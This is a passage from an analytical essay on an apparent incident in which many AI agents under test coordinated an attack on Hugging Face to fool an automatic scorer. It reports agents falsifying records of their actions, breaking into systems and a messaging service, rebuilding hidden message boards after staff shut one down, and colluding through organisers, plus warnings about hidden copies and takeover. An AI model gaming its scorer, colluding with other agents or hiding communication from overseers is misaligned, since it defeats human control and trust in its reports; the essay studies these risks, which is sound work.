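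The agents were trying to pass a test and did not try to seize power. In all the cases Wijk and colleagues saw of agents trying to falsify records of their actions, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the tests, and later found that the tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's settings.

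Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They warn that the copies may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they could not rule out that the copies had deliberately misled them.

### Leaders, conventions and mistakes

The agents had to work out whom to follow and how to avoid getting in one another's way, as human plotters do, rather than acting as a single mind.

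One agent became a leading organiser within about a day. It had no rank, but it had another agent's notes and a much larger budget for its work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser. An AI can therefore quickly acquire something like standing among other AIs, though this doesn't show whether soldiers would grant it any.

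Conventions took longer to spread. On 9 July an agent announced a personal mailbox where others could leave messages, and nobody used it. Another agent appears to have invented the same thing independently about five hours later, and the idea caught on. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents began signing important messages, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

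The group also depended on its organisers. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then, and activity dropped sharply. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, so losing the organisers may not fully explain the drop.

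Secrecy mattered less than Finnveden's argument assumes, because a conspiracy can survive discovery if the people who find it do not understand it. On 27 June, during an earlier test, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says that the managers responsible did not grasp the importance of the messages at the time. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had broken into the service that carried the messages, and the company took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity linked to the attack on Hugging Face until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

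### Bearing a risk together

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group learn about the scorer. When one agent hesitated to run an experiment it had promised, another pressed it to go ahead, and it seems to have given in.

However, the recruiters for these experiments looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent noted that its prospects might already be close to nothing and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another dropped an experiment after deciding that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit. In the colonels' game, a player with almost nothing to lose needs hardly any confidence in the other player, so such agents had a much easier choice than an officer who faces execution.

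In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark goes further. He thinks the attack shows that humans are much worse than AI systems at coordinating, partly because the agents sacrificed themselves. But the agents risked only a failed test, and people who risk as little, such as strangers editing an online encyclopedia, also cooperate in large numbers. To compare AIs with officers, we would need to know what AIs do when failure threatens something they are strongly trying to protect.

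Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, she says another jump like this in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expects the most capable agents to be able to do this within six months, and thinks it could plausibly end in a takeover. The incident is better evidence for her concern about cooperation than for her concern about ambition, since the agents' aims were narrow.

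Redwood Research argues that cooperation could be dangerous even if models stay mostly short-sighted. Agents whose only goal is to finish their tasks might badly weaken a company's security, leave a lasting foothold in its systems, or pass on harmful ideas that spread to later models. A misaligned AI could then exploit any of these without having recruited the agents.
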